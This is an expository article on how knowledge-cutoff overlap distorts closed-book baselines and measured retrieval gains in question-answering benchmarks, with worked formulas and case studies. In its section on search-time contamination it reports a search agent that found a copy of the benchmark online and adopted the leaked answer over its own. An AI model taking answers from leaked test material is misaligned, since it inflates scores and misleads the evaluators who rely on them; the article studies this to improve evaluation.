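# Knowledge-cutoff overlap in closed-book baselines for recent question-answering benchmarks

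## Closed-book baselines, training cutoffs and the dates that matter

A large language model can answer a factual question from memory, using what it learned in training, or from documents retrieved by a search. To measure how much search contributes, researchers ask the same model the same questions both ways and compare the scores. The questions usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. The comparison is flawed if those answers were already public by the model's cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model may have learned them in training, so the difference between the two scores is no longer a clean measure of what search adds. This problem, called knowledge-cutoff overlap, can occur even when the benchmark is newer than the cutoff.

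### Memory and search

A language model stores facts implicitly in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model predicts hidden pieces of text, and each wrong prediction shifts the weights a little. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses T5, a Google model that learns by filling gaps in sentences. If the training text often connects Franklin D. Roosevelt with January 1882, the model fills the gaps better when its weights encode that connection, so training tends to preserve it. Roberts et al. then fine-tuned T5, training it further on pairs of questions and answers, so that it would give Roosevelt's birth date without a text to consult.

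Roberts and colleagues called the task "closed-book question answering", after exams for which students have to learn everything beforehand. Bigger models did better. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, a T5 with 220 million weights scored 29.1% and one with 11 billion scored 50.1%. But they also pointed out that the training method doesn't guarantee that a model learns any particular fact.

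Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model text to consult when answering a question. In the usual version, software splits a collection of documents into passages, finds the few closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. With a search agent, the model writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. In both cases, the model can still answer from memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) therefore notes two possible explanations for a good RAG score: the model already had the knowledge, or its answer depended on the documents. A citation does not show which explanation is correct, because the model may have attached a source to an answer it already had.

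A closed-book baseline is the model's accuracy when it gets only the question, with no documents, search or other tools. In the retrieval condition, the same model answers the same questions with retrieved documents or a search tool. Retrieval gain is accuracy in the retrieval condition minus closed-book accuracy, in percentage points, so a model that scores 30% from memory and 70% with search has a gain of 40 points. Some researchers add a third run with "gold evidence", the exact passages that contain the answer, to measure how well the model answers when the search cannot fail.

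*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, notes that a correct closed-book answer cannot be credited to retrieval, but does not prove that the model memorised anything. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that models correctly answer between 31% and 78% of the questions in current multi-hop benchmarks without retrieval, although those questions are supposed to require combining several pieces of evidence.

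### Five dates

People call a benchmark "recent" based on any of several dates. The timeline below uses an invented benchmark and a real model to follow one question through five of these dates.

| Date | Event | Which date this is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026 | A company announces its new chief executive | Fact date |
| 14 March 2026 | A newspaper profile mentions the appointment | Date of the source article |
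| 18 May 2026 | The training data of GPT-6.2 Astra ends | Model's cutoff |
| 20 August 2026 | Researchers publish a benchmark built from the newspaper's articles | Benchmark's release |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's release |

The cutoff comes from OpenAI's *Compare models* and *All models*, and the release date from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions. The chief executive's name had been public for ten weeks when the training data ended, so it could have been in that data even though the benchmark came out three months after the cutoff.

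Whether a model could have learned an answer depends on the model's cutoff and on the fact date, the day the fact first became public. If the fact date is later than the cutoff, the question is a post-cutoff question for that model. Knowledge overlap is the share of a benchmark's questions whose answers were public before the cutoff. If 600 of 1,000 answers were, the overlap is 60%. Overlap is specific to one benchmark and one model, and a model with a later cutoff will have a higher overlap on the same questions.

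The benchmark's release date matters for a different problem, item leakage, in which the training data contains the benchmark's own questions and answers. The source article's date is a poor substitute for the fact date because newspapers often repeat old facts.

A model's release date is also a poor stand-in for its cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* gives the model's cutoff as 1 October 2023, while Epoch AI records its release date as 13 May 2024. Models that share a name can also have different cutoffs. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on data up to March 2023 and the 70-billion-parameter version on data up to December 2023. According to release notes quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025), OpenAI moved the cutoff of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name.

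Some developers publish no cutoff. For this reason, *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models admit to missing knowledge, lists release dates and cutoffs in separate columns. Its document collection stops at 31 March 2025, and it marks every model released after that date without a published cutoff as possibly trained on newer pages.

The stated cutoff is the date a developer publishes, if it publishes one. The effective cutoff, after which tests show the model's knowledge dropping off, can be earlier. Anthropic publishes something close to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has training data through July 2025, but Anthropic says its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025.

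### How MultiHop-RAG's questions became knowable

*MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024), released in January 2024, contains 2,556 questions based on 609 English-language news articles published between 26 September and 26 December 2023. Tang and Yang chose this period because it fell after the knowledge cutoffs of some widely used models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA. GPT-4 rewrote sentences from the articles as short claims, then wrote questions that combine two to four claims about the same person, company or topic.

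One question asks whether CNBC's report on Nike's net income and a report in *The Age* on the ten-year US Treasury yield both showed a decrease. CNBC published its report on 28 September 2023, and *The Age* published its report on 4 October. A model needs both figures to be sure of the answer, so the question's fact date is 4 October. Other questions draw on older material, such as one that rests partly on a *Fortune* passage recalling that the Federal Reserve had to raise interest rates after an earlier housing boom. A model could have learned this from text written long before the article.

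The precaution worked for the strongest models in the original test. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4 version that Tang and Yang used had a knowledge cutoff of April 2023, five months before the first article. It scored 56% with retrieved passages and 89% with the gold evidence, though the second figure excludes questions that the articles don't answer. Tang and Yang did not run a closed-book baseline, but it would have shown little recall of that autumn's news.

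The next table lists cutoffs for the developers' newer models, taken from the developers' own documents. The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's model comparison, and the Llama 3 cutoffs come from Meta's model card. The cutoffs for the later GPT models come from the GPT-4o page already mentioned, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* and OpenAI's *GPT-4.1*.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Part of the news window before the cutoff |
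|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Early 2023 | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo, preview version | April 2023 | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | None |
| GPT-4o, original version | 1 October 2023 | The first few days |
| GPT-4 Turbo, later version | 1 December 2023 | About two of the three months |
| Llama 3 70B | December 2023 | Most or all (Meta gives no day) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | All |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 June 2024 | All |

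The questions stayed the same, but which facts a model could have learned from training depends on its cutoff. GPT-4 Turbo's preview version could not have learned any of the facts from that autumn, while the later version could have learned most of them. Claude 3 Opus came out a month after the benchmark, but its training data ends before the first article, so it could not have learned the news in the questions either. The Nike question relies on two facts, and only the company's income was public before GPT-4o's original cutoff. The Treasury yield became public afterward.

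The last column shows only what a model had the chance to learn. Still, if GPT-4.1 beats the old 56% on MultiHop-RAG today, the score alone doesn't show whether the gain comes from better use of the passages or from news in its training data.

Using newer articles avoids the overlap only temporarily. *GRADE* (2025) used the same method with news from July 2024 to April 2025, which was after the cutoffs of the models it tested. Claude Fable 5 has training data up to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and OpenAI's *Models* lists 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Both dates are well after the period GRADE covers.

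### Three ways to be right without retrieval

A correct closed-book answer may come from recall of the fact, recall of the test question itself, or inference or guessing. The closed-book score counts all of these, although only recall of the fact is knowledge overlap in the strict sense.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of models answering from memory in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* They asked three of Alibaba's Qwen models for the latest film Denis Villeneuve had been involved in. The two with 2023 cutoffs answered *Dune* (2021). Qwen3-32B, with a mid-2024 cutoff and fewer than half as many parameters, answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). They then asked the same models, without retrieval, film and sports questions written in March 2024. Accuracy rose with the cutoff, from 24.4% to 34.3% to 43.9% on the film questions and from 3.8%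 to 11.6% to 27.4% on sports questions about fast-changing facts.

Newer models are also better in general, and Lin and colleagues try to rule this out as the explanation by noting that the newest Qwen's rating on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, was only 6.7% higher than the oldest one's. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because LMArena ratings work like chess ratings, where the difference in points matters and the percentage means little. The 84-point gap corresponds to winning about 62% of the votes. General ability is a less plausible explanation for the sports result, because it doesn't help much with a fact that changed last month. Leaked questions might account for part of Qwen3's score, since its cutoff falls after the questions were written, but they cannot account for the middle model's improvement, because its training data ends in October 2023.

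Recall of test questions has been studied for longer. Within months of the T5 result, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined the three question sets that Roberts and colleagues had used and found that around 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training questions. On one of the sets, Natural Questions, the largest T5 got 77.2% of the duplicated questions right, but only 9.4% of those whose answers never appeared in the training questions. Some of that gap reflects difficulty, because common answers such as countries and public figures turn up less often in the second group. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2021) found the same pattern with BART, a smaller model. BART scored between 23% and 30% on the three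 older sets and 1.5% on a set where only 1% of the test questions had a duplicate. Training it on the passages that contained the answers raised this only to 1.8%.

Leaked questions and learned facts call for different precautions. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NeoQA*, published their test set in encrypted form, which helps to keep the questions out of later training data. Encryption would do nothing for a benchmark about real news, because the facts are in the newspapers too. (NeoQA avoids that problem by using invented events.)

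Finally, a model can answer correctly without remembering either the fact or the question. One MultiHop-RAG question asks which platform three articles discuss in connection with AI copies of singers' voices, "reaction" content and young people's overnight phone use. Many people would guess the answer, YouTube, without having seen the articles. Glockner and colleagues measured this effect on weekly news quizzes with four options per question. Even on news from after its training data ended, GPT-4 Turbo scored above the 25% expected from blind guessing, probably because common sense eliminates some of the options.

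The score a model can get by guessing depends on the form of the answers. In MultiHop-RAG, 1,439 of the 2,556 questions ask for a comparison or an order of events, and the answer is typically yes or no, or before or after. Guessing between the two options on those questions alone would give a score of about 28% on the whole benchmark. Another 301 questions have no answer in the articles, and the correct response is "insufficient information", so a model that gives that response to every question scores nearly 12%.

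Repeated attempts can inflate the figure further. When a model tries each question k times, researchers report either avg@k, the mean accuracy over the attempts, or pass@k, the share of questions it gets right at least once. For a model that guesses blindly and independently among four options, avg@4 is about 25%, while pass@4 is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

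## How remembered answers change the measured benefit of retrieval

A model gains little from looking up an answer it already remembers. If a benchmark contains many such answers, the average gain from retrieval will usually be smaller than the gain on questions the model can't answer from memory.

### The gain formula

We can see how much remembered answers reduce the measured retrieval gain by dividing the questions into those whose answers the model remembers and those whose answers it doesn't. Five numbers then determine the gain.

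| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Share of questions whose answers the model remembers | 0.4 |
| a | Closed-book accuracy on the remembered questions | 1 |
| g | Closed-book accuracy on the other questions | 0.05 |
| r₁ | Accuracy with retrieval on the remembered questions | 0.95 |
| r₀ | Accuracy with retrieval on the other questions | 0.6 |

The share k is usually lower than the knowledge overlap, because a model does not retain everything that was public before its cutoff. If 60% of the answers were public and the model remembers two thirds of those, k is 0.4.

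g is usually above zero because models can guess or infer some answers. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four-option questions about 2024 events that happened after the models' training data ended. Without documents, the models scored 28%, 28% and 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With retrieval, they scored between 65% and 75%.

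Closed-book accuracy is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size: ka + (1 − k)g. Accuracy with retrieval is kr₁ + (1 − k)r₀. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain:

gain = k(r₁ − a) + (1 − k)(r₀ − g)

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with the values in the table, the model without retrieval would correctly answer all 400 remembered questions and 30 of the other 600, for an accuracy of 43%. With retrieval, it would correctly answer 380 of the remembered questions and 360 of the others, raising accuracy by 31 points to 74%. On the 600 questions that the model does not remember, accuracy would rise by 55 points, from 5% to 60%.

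Both figures are correct. Search adds 31 points on this particular set of questions and 55 points when the model lacks the answer. Researchers distort the benefit of retrieval when they report the first figure as if it were the second.

Only k varies in the next table. The last column is the gain divided by the share of questions the model gets wrong without retrieval.

| k | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain in points | Gain divided by closed-book errors |
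|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 55 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 67% | 43 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 74% | 31 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 81% | 19 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 88% | 7 | 37% |

Retrieval works equally well in every row, but the measured gain from it falls by 6 points for each 10-point rise in k, even as the score with retrieval rises. A newer model could therefore get the highest score yet on the benchmark and show almost no measured gain from retrieval.

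### When documents displace a correct memory

In the example, retrieval makes 5% of the remembered answers wrong, but real losses can be much larger. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured them in small models, using 1,000 questions from two older benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each model first answered from memory, and Pandey counted the questions it got right as known and the rest as unknown. The model then answered the same questions again with text retrieved from a collection of 500,000 Wikipedia passages.

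Qwen2.5-7B knew 18.5% of the answers. With retrieved passages, it got only 48.8% of the known questions right, a loss of 51.2 points, and 8.0% of the unknown ones. Pandey combines these figures as in the formula above, which gives a net effect of 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or about −3 points. Retrieval made the model worse overall, even though it helped with the unknown questions. When Pandey put a passage containing the answer first in the list, the net effect was a gain of 4.2 points.

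These losses are probably near the high end. The models were small and the search was poor. The better of the two basic search methods found a passage containing the answer among its top five results for only 16.3% of the questions. The questions were also sorted into known and unknown using a single run, which makes a equal to 1 and g equal to 0 by construction. A lucky guess in that run counts as knowledge, so some of the measured loss may come from questions the model first guessed correctly and later missed.

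The measured benefit of retrieval also depends on the instructions given to the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) examines a system that tells its model to answer only from the passages provided. The model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with the ones its search retrieved. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but "Not enough information" when it had passages. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer all 147 questions. A more permissive instruction did little to help in Pandey's tests. Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.0% when told to use the passages, 12.5% when told it could fall back on its own knowledge, and 19.5% with no passages.

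A model can also answer from memory when it is given documents. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a test in which researchers edited passages and checked whether the model's claims followed the edits. Qwen2.5-7B's claims did not follow the edits in 13.2% of cases where it could produce the claim without any passage, and in 2.9% of cases where it could not. Accuracy with retrieval therefore still includes some recall, which is hard to detect without such a test because passages usually agree with what the model remembers.

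### Normalised gain

The last column of the table above adjusts the gain by dividing it by the closed-book error rate. This normalised gain is the net share of the model's errors that retrieval corrects. In the worked example, it is 31 divided by 57, or 54%.

If the model always answers remembered questions correctly, with and without retrieval, then a and r₁ are both 1. The remembered questions then add nothing to the gain or the errors, so the gain divided by the errors is [(1 − k)(r₀ − g)]/[(1 − k)(1 − g)]. The factor 1 − k cancels, leaving (r₀ − g)/(1 − g), which is 55/95 or 58% in the example. The result is the same for any k below 1, so the correction removes the dilution exactly.

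The normalised gain is no longer exact if either condition fails, unless retrieval happens to correct the same share of errors in both groups. If retrieval makes some remembered answers wrong, those losses count against the gain while the pool of errors shrinks, so the normalised gain is too low. In the table, when retrieval causes a loss of 5% of remembered answers, the normalised gain falls from 58% to 37% as k rises to 0.8. For Pandey's Qwen2.5-7B, the normalised gain is about −4%, which has the wrong sign, since retrieval corrected 8% of the errors on unknown questions.

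Unreliable recall can push the figure in the opposite direction, because retrieval gets credit for remembered answers that the model doesn't always produce without it. If the model in the example produces a remembered answer only 80% of the time without retrieval, closed-book accuracy falls to 35%, the gain rises to 39 points, and the normalised gain becomes 60%, slightly above the correct 58%.

Normalising the gain also amplifies noise, especially on benchmarks where the model answers many questions from memory, which are the ones that most need the correction. When a model scores 81% from memory, a random error of one point in the gain changes the normalised gain by more than five points.

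### Models with different cutoffs

Dilution is a bigger problem because it doesn't affect every model equally. A later cutoff usually means a larger k on the same questions, so ranking models by gain can amount to ranking them by the age of their training data.

Suppose two hypothetical models have the accuracies of the worked example, but the older one remembers 10% of the answers and the newer one 50%. The older model scores 14.5% without retrieval and 63.5% with it, a gain of 49 points. The newer model scores 52.5% and 77.5%, a gain of 25 points. Neither the older model's larger gain nor the newer model's higher score with retrieval shows better use of search, because search raises both models' accuracy from 5% to 60% on the questions they do not remember. Even if the newer model reached 70% with search on those questions, its gain would be only 30 points.

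Dige, Willes and Emerson (2024), of the Vector Institute in Toronto, found a real case of this in *Evaluating RAG System Performance*. They tested two versions of GPT-4 on MultiHop-RAG, one with a cutoff before the benchmark's news articles and one with a cutoff near the end of the period the articles cover. They scored answers from 0 to 1 using Answer Correctness, which combines factual agreement, as judged by GPT-4o, with similarity in meaning.

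| GPT-4 version | Cutoff | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | April 2023 | 0.292 | 0.500 | 0.208 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | December 2023 | 0.377 | 0.514 | 0.137 |

The newer version's gain is a third smaller, although it scored slightly higher with retrieval. Almost all of the difference comes from the closed-book scores. This fits the dilution account well, but the two versions may differ in more than their cutoffs, and Dige and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores. A gap remains after normalising, with gains of 29% for the older version and 22% for the newer one. One likely reason is that a correct but wordy answer can score well below 1 on Answer Correctness, so the distance to 1 overstates how many errors are left to fix.

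A second experiment gave the researchers more control over what the model had learned. They took Ontario court decisions too recent to have been in the original training data of Meta's Llama-3-8B, and trained the model further on questions about 500 of them. After this training, the gain from retrieval fell from 0.278 to 0.246 on those 500 decisions, and from 0.233 to 0.224 on 100 later decisions that the model had not trained on. Dilution would produce a larger fall on the decisions used in training, as happened here, but the difference between the two falls is small enough to be chance.

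### How overlap can inflate the gain

Remembered questions can also raise the average gain. According to the formula, this happens when retrieval helps more on them than on the other questions, that is, when r₁ − a is larger than r₀ − g. This is hardly possible when the model recalls the answers perfectly, because retrieval has nothing to add, but it is possible when the model only half remembers them.

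Suppose a model has some memory of the answers to 40% of the questions. It gets 30% of these questions right without search and 90% with it. On the remaining questions, which involve facts entirely new to the model, search raises accuracy from 5% to 50%. The overall gain is 51 points, compared with 45 on the new facts alone. The closed-book baseline does not reflect most of the model's memory, because the model gets most of the partly remembered questions wrong without search.

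A faint memory can help at several stages, including the search query. If a question asks where the director of a prize-winning film was born, a model that remembers the director's name can search for it directly, while a model that doesn't must first find out which film won. A search agent might even start from a suspected answer and look for pages that confirm it, which is the behaviour *LiveBrowseComp* tests for.

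Many systems also judge the search results with a reranker, a model that sorts them by relevance before the answering model reads them. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, compared rerankers on established test collections and on 148 new queries about events after April 2025. They report that scores were 5% to 15% lower on the new queries and take this as a sign that rerankers struggle with unfamiliar content. The evidence is weak because the collections differ in difficulty. MonoT5-3B, one of the better rerankers, scored from 32 to 81 out of 100 on the established collections, and a version of it scored 61 on the new queries.

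Models may also have more trouble using retrieved documents when the facts are recent. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated 31,510 questions from news published between January 2020 and December 2024. The questions are worded as forecasts, such as whether a committee will vote for a bill by a certain month. Without documents, average accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7% over the period, ending close to chance. Retrieving earlier news articles improved accuracy, but it still declined over time.

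One test gave each model the article that contained the answer. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did worse on newer articles. Search failures cannot explain this drop, because the models did not have to search. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models' internal knowledge was out of date. The models may also have remembered some of the older events and not relied entirely on the article. In either case, a benchmark about older news would overstate how well a model with documents answers questions about current events.

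### Search-time contamination

A search tool can also find the test itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, use the term search-time contamination for cases in which a search returns material from the benchmark that contains clues to an answer. This resembles item leakage, except that the answer reaches the model during the test, so a model with clean training data is equally exposed. The contamination raises the retrieval score but not the closed-book score, which inflates the measured gain from retrieval.

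Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions), and GPQA (difficult science questions that each agent answered four times). They flagged a question whenever the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

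| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, then found a different one in a copy of the benchmark and adopted it. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. Since they make up roughly 3% of the benchmark, the effect on the total score is half a point or less.

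That is far smaller than the total benefit of search, which roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam. But the check covered only one website and looked only at page addresses. In another run, the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, and scores fell on both Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Some of the excluded pages may have contained test answers, while others may just have been useful. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, so the rates for Perplexity do not apply to them.

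Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers anywhere on the web. They ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks, with search on and off, and used another model to check whether the pages it visited revealed the answers. Leaks were most common on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions that study sites have copied widely. The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of these questions.

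Search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. With search, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the others. If it had answered both sets at the lower rate, its score would have been about 2.5 points lower, so leaks would explain roughly a sixth of the gain. This assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high for leaked answers alone, because by their count the agent saw the answers to only three of those 149 questions, which could add two points at most.

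Leaks can be frequent without distorting results much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks had little room to raise its score.

### LiveSearchBench: the same test on older and newer facts

Overlap shrinks the measured gain from retrieval by adding questions that models can already answer without it, but half-remembered facts and better coverage of old events can enlarge the gain. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) shows which effect is larger in one setting by testing the same models on the same kinds of questions about older and newer facts.

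The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ICLR 2026, country, Brazil". A program compares two snapshots of the database and keeps the triples that are new or whose object has changed. It removes uninformative relations, ambiguous names and contradictory entries, then writes questions at three levels.

A level 1 question asks for a single fact, such as the country that will host ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Level 2 adds conditions until only one answer fits, as in "Which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr?" Level 3 makes a condition vaguer, for instance by replacing "Al Nassr" with "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another link to the chain. A database query confirms that each question has exactly one answer.

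The 2021 batch uses changes between September and December 2021, which the tested models had probably seen in training. The 2025 batch uses changes between May and August 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each batch has 150 questions at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 50 at level 3. In the table, "standard retrieval" means that the model receives up to three retrieved passages. Each score is the unweighted average of the scores for the three levels.

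| Model | 2021: direct answer | 2021: standard retrieval | 2021: gain | 2025: direct answer | 2025: standard retrieval | 2025: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.0% | 26.7% | 9.7 | 3.3% | 13.2% | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7% | 36.3% | 24.6 | 2.8% | 16.1% | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 40.3% | 24.3 | 6.1% | 22.4% | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 52.8% | 31.9 | 7.0% | 26.6% | 19.6 |

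Direct answers became much less accurate, as expected when memory no longer helps. The gains from retrieval in 2025 fell by a third or more for the Qwen models and hardly changed for Llama, although less dilution by remembered answers should have made them larger, all else being equal.

Loss of recall alone can't explain this. Suppose Qwen2.5-3B remembered 11.7% of the 2021 answers, kept all of them when it had passages, and did no better on the other 2021 questions than on the 2025 questions. Its 2021 score with retrieval would then have been about 26%, ten points below the actual figure. So retrieval must have either worked better on the 2021 questions or helped the model recall answers it didn't give without passages.

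One plausible reason is that, by 2025, people had had four years to write online about the facts from 2021. The newer questions may also be harder by chance, as *LiveSearchBench* acknowledges. For 2025, some methods did worse on single facts than on level 2 questions. *LiveSearchBench* attributes this to rare or newly added names that search engines cover poorly. The extra conditions in a level 2 question give the search more information to use.

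Llama's gain looks steady partly because the averaging gives the 50 questions at level 3 as much weight as the 150 at level 1. On the level 3 questions from 2021, Llama scored 20% from memory and 12% with retrieval. If every question counts equally, its gain falls from 14.3 points to 11.3. With Search-R1-Base, a version of the model trained to run its own searches, the gain falls further, from 27.9 points to 15.5 on the original averages.

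*LiveSearchBench* nevertheless describes the advantage of retrieval as substantially larger in 2025. For Qwen2.5-3B, the advantage grew as a ratio but nearly halved in percentage points. Retrieval multiplied the model's accuracy by about three in 2021 and by almost six in 2025, mainly because the later closed-book score was so close to zero.

The paper also claims both that older benchmarks overstate the role of retrieval and that they undervalue it. These claims seem contradictory, but the formula suggests a way to reconcile them. The score with retrieval includes remembered answers, so it overstates how much retrieval contributes. The gain subtracts those answers but still averages over questions where retrieval had little to add, so it can understate the benefit. The paper's own evidence for the claims is less clear because it compares pass@k without search to a single attempt with search.

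Finally, a triple that is new to Wikidata may describe an old fact, since volunteers often fill gaps years later. The footballer in the example is Cristiano Ronaldo, who had joined Al Nassr by the start of 2023. The 2025 batch may therefore contain some facts that the models could have learned. The low closed-book scores don't rule this out, because facts that take years to reach Wikidata are often obscure.

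### EvoWiki: when old and new facts are equally easy to find

*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also compared versions of Wikidata, but controlled what the models could retrieve. It used snapshots from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024 to sort facts about people into three types. Stable facts stayed the same throughout, evolved facts existed in 2021 but changed later, and uncharted facts appeared only after January 2024, the assumed cutoff for the models. To limit the number of old facts that looked new because they were added to Wikidata late, it kept an evolved or uncharted fact only if the May 2024 version of the relevant Wikipedia page supported it and the earlier version did not.

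The models searched a fixed collection of 15,000 Wikipedia pages, including the pages that contained the answers. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about a single fact, using Contriever, a search method that matches texts by meaning.

| Type of fact | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 31.6% | 77.9% | 46.3 | 68% |
| Evolved | 7.0% | 49.0% | 42.0 | 45% |
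| Uncharted | 10.8% | 72.7% | 61.9 | 69% |

Dilution appears here much as the formula predicts. The gain is almost 16 points smaller on stable facts than on uncharted ones, but the normalised gain is nearly identical. The results probably differ from LiveSearchBench's because the collection was fixed, which made new facts about as easy to find as old ones. When Tang and colleagues added 370,000 random Wikipedia articles to the collection, the normalised gains diverged to 55% for stable facts and 61% for uncharted ones.

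Evolved facts do not fit neatly into either group of the formula, because the model often remembers an outdated answer. Llama's closed-book score on them rises from 7.0% to 24.6% if outdated answers count as correct. Old answers persist even when the model is shown the right sentence from Wikipedia. With that sentence, it scored 75% on evolved facts, compared with 87% on stable and 84% on uncharted ones. A benchmark with many recently changed facts can therefore show a smaller gain from retrieval than one with entirely new facts, even though the model knows almost none of the current answers in either.

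On questions that combine several facts, whether retrieval seemed to help depended on the age of the facts. With the original collection and Contriever, retrieval lowered Llama's accuracy on stable facts from 22.2% to 19.4% but raised it on uncharted facts from 17.9% to 21.4%.

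## The case for questions the model cannot have learned

If remembered answers distort the comparison, researchers can limit the questions to facts the model had no chance to learn. The share of remembered answers, k, is then zero, and the gain formula reduces to r₀ − g, which is accuracy with retrieval minus accuracy from guessing and inference. On this view, the closed-book score becomes a true baseline, and the gain measures what retrieval adds.

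In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) argue that older question sets no longer show clearly how much search helps. Without internet access, strong models answer 62.5% of SimpleQA and 82.9% of TriviaQA. Post-cutoff questions avoid this problem without requiring researchers to inspect the training data or work out what each model has memorized. They also allow a fair comparison between models with different cutoffs, since none of the models has been trained on the answers. Closed-book scores are low, which leaves plenty of room for search to improve them.

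### News quizzes and FreshQA

The news is the easiest place to find new facts. RealTime QA, which started in 2022, took multiple-choice questions from the weekly quizzes of outlets such as CNN and *The Week*. This gave it new questions and answers every week, but only a handful.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) keeps the questions fixed and updates the answers. Its benchmark, FreshQA, has 600 questions, split equally at first among four types. The answers to never-changing questions almost never change, those to slow-changing questions change over several years, and those to fast-changing questions change within a year. False-premise questions contain a mistake, which the model has to point out to get credit. For example, one question asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, a tournament he didn't play in.

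In April 2023, the best model without search answered 46.4% of the questions correctly under the more lenient of two scoring rules. GPT-4's accuracy never exceeded 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent facts, partly because it declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing ones. When Vu and colleagues added Google results to the prompt, GPT-4's overall accuracy rose by 32.6 points.

They also noticed that a model can answer a question about current facts correctly from outdated knowledge. When they wrote the paper, *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series. It had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could name the latest winner correctly without knowing about the later award.

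### How LiveNewsBench makes its questions

Zhang and colleagues replace the questions as well as the answers. Their pipeline, LiveNewsBench, starts from Wikipedia's daily list of current events. For each event, GPT-4.1 writes a search query, and a search engine looks for articles from about 100 approved news outlets. It accepts only articles published from three days before the event's Wikipedia date to 11 days after it. GPT-4.1 then discards articles about other events, leaving an average of 5.3 articles per event.

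GPT-5.1 reads the articles and writes a question that requires combining several of them, or skips the event if it can't find a good one. It then answers the question again from the same articles, and the pipeline keeps the question only if the two answers agree. In the last automatic step, GPT-5.1 checks each question against a reworded version of the rules, which require a short factual answer that won't change and that nobody could infer from older knowledge.

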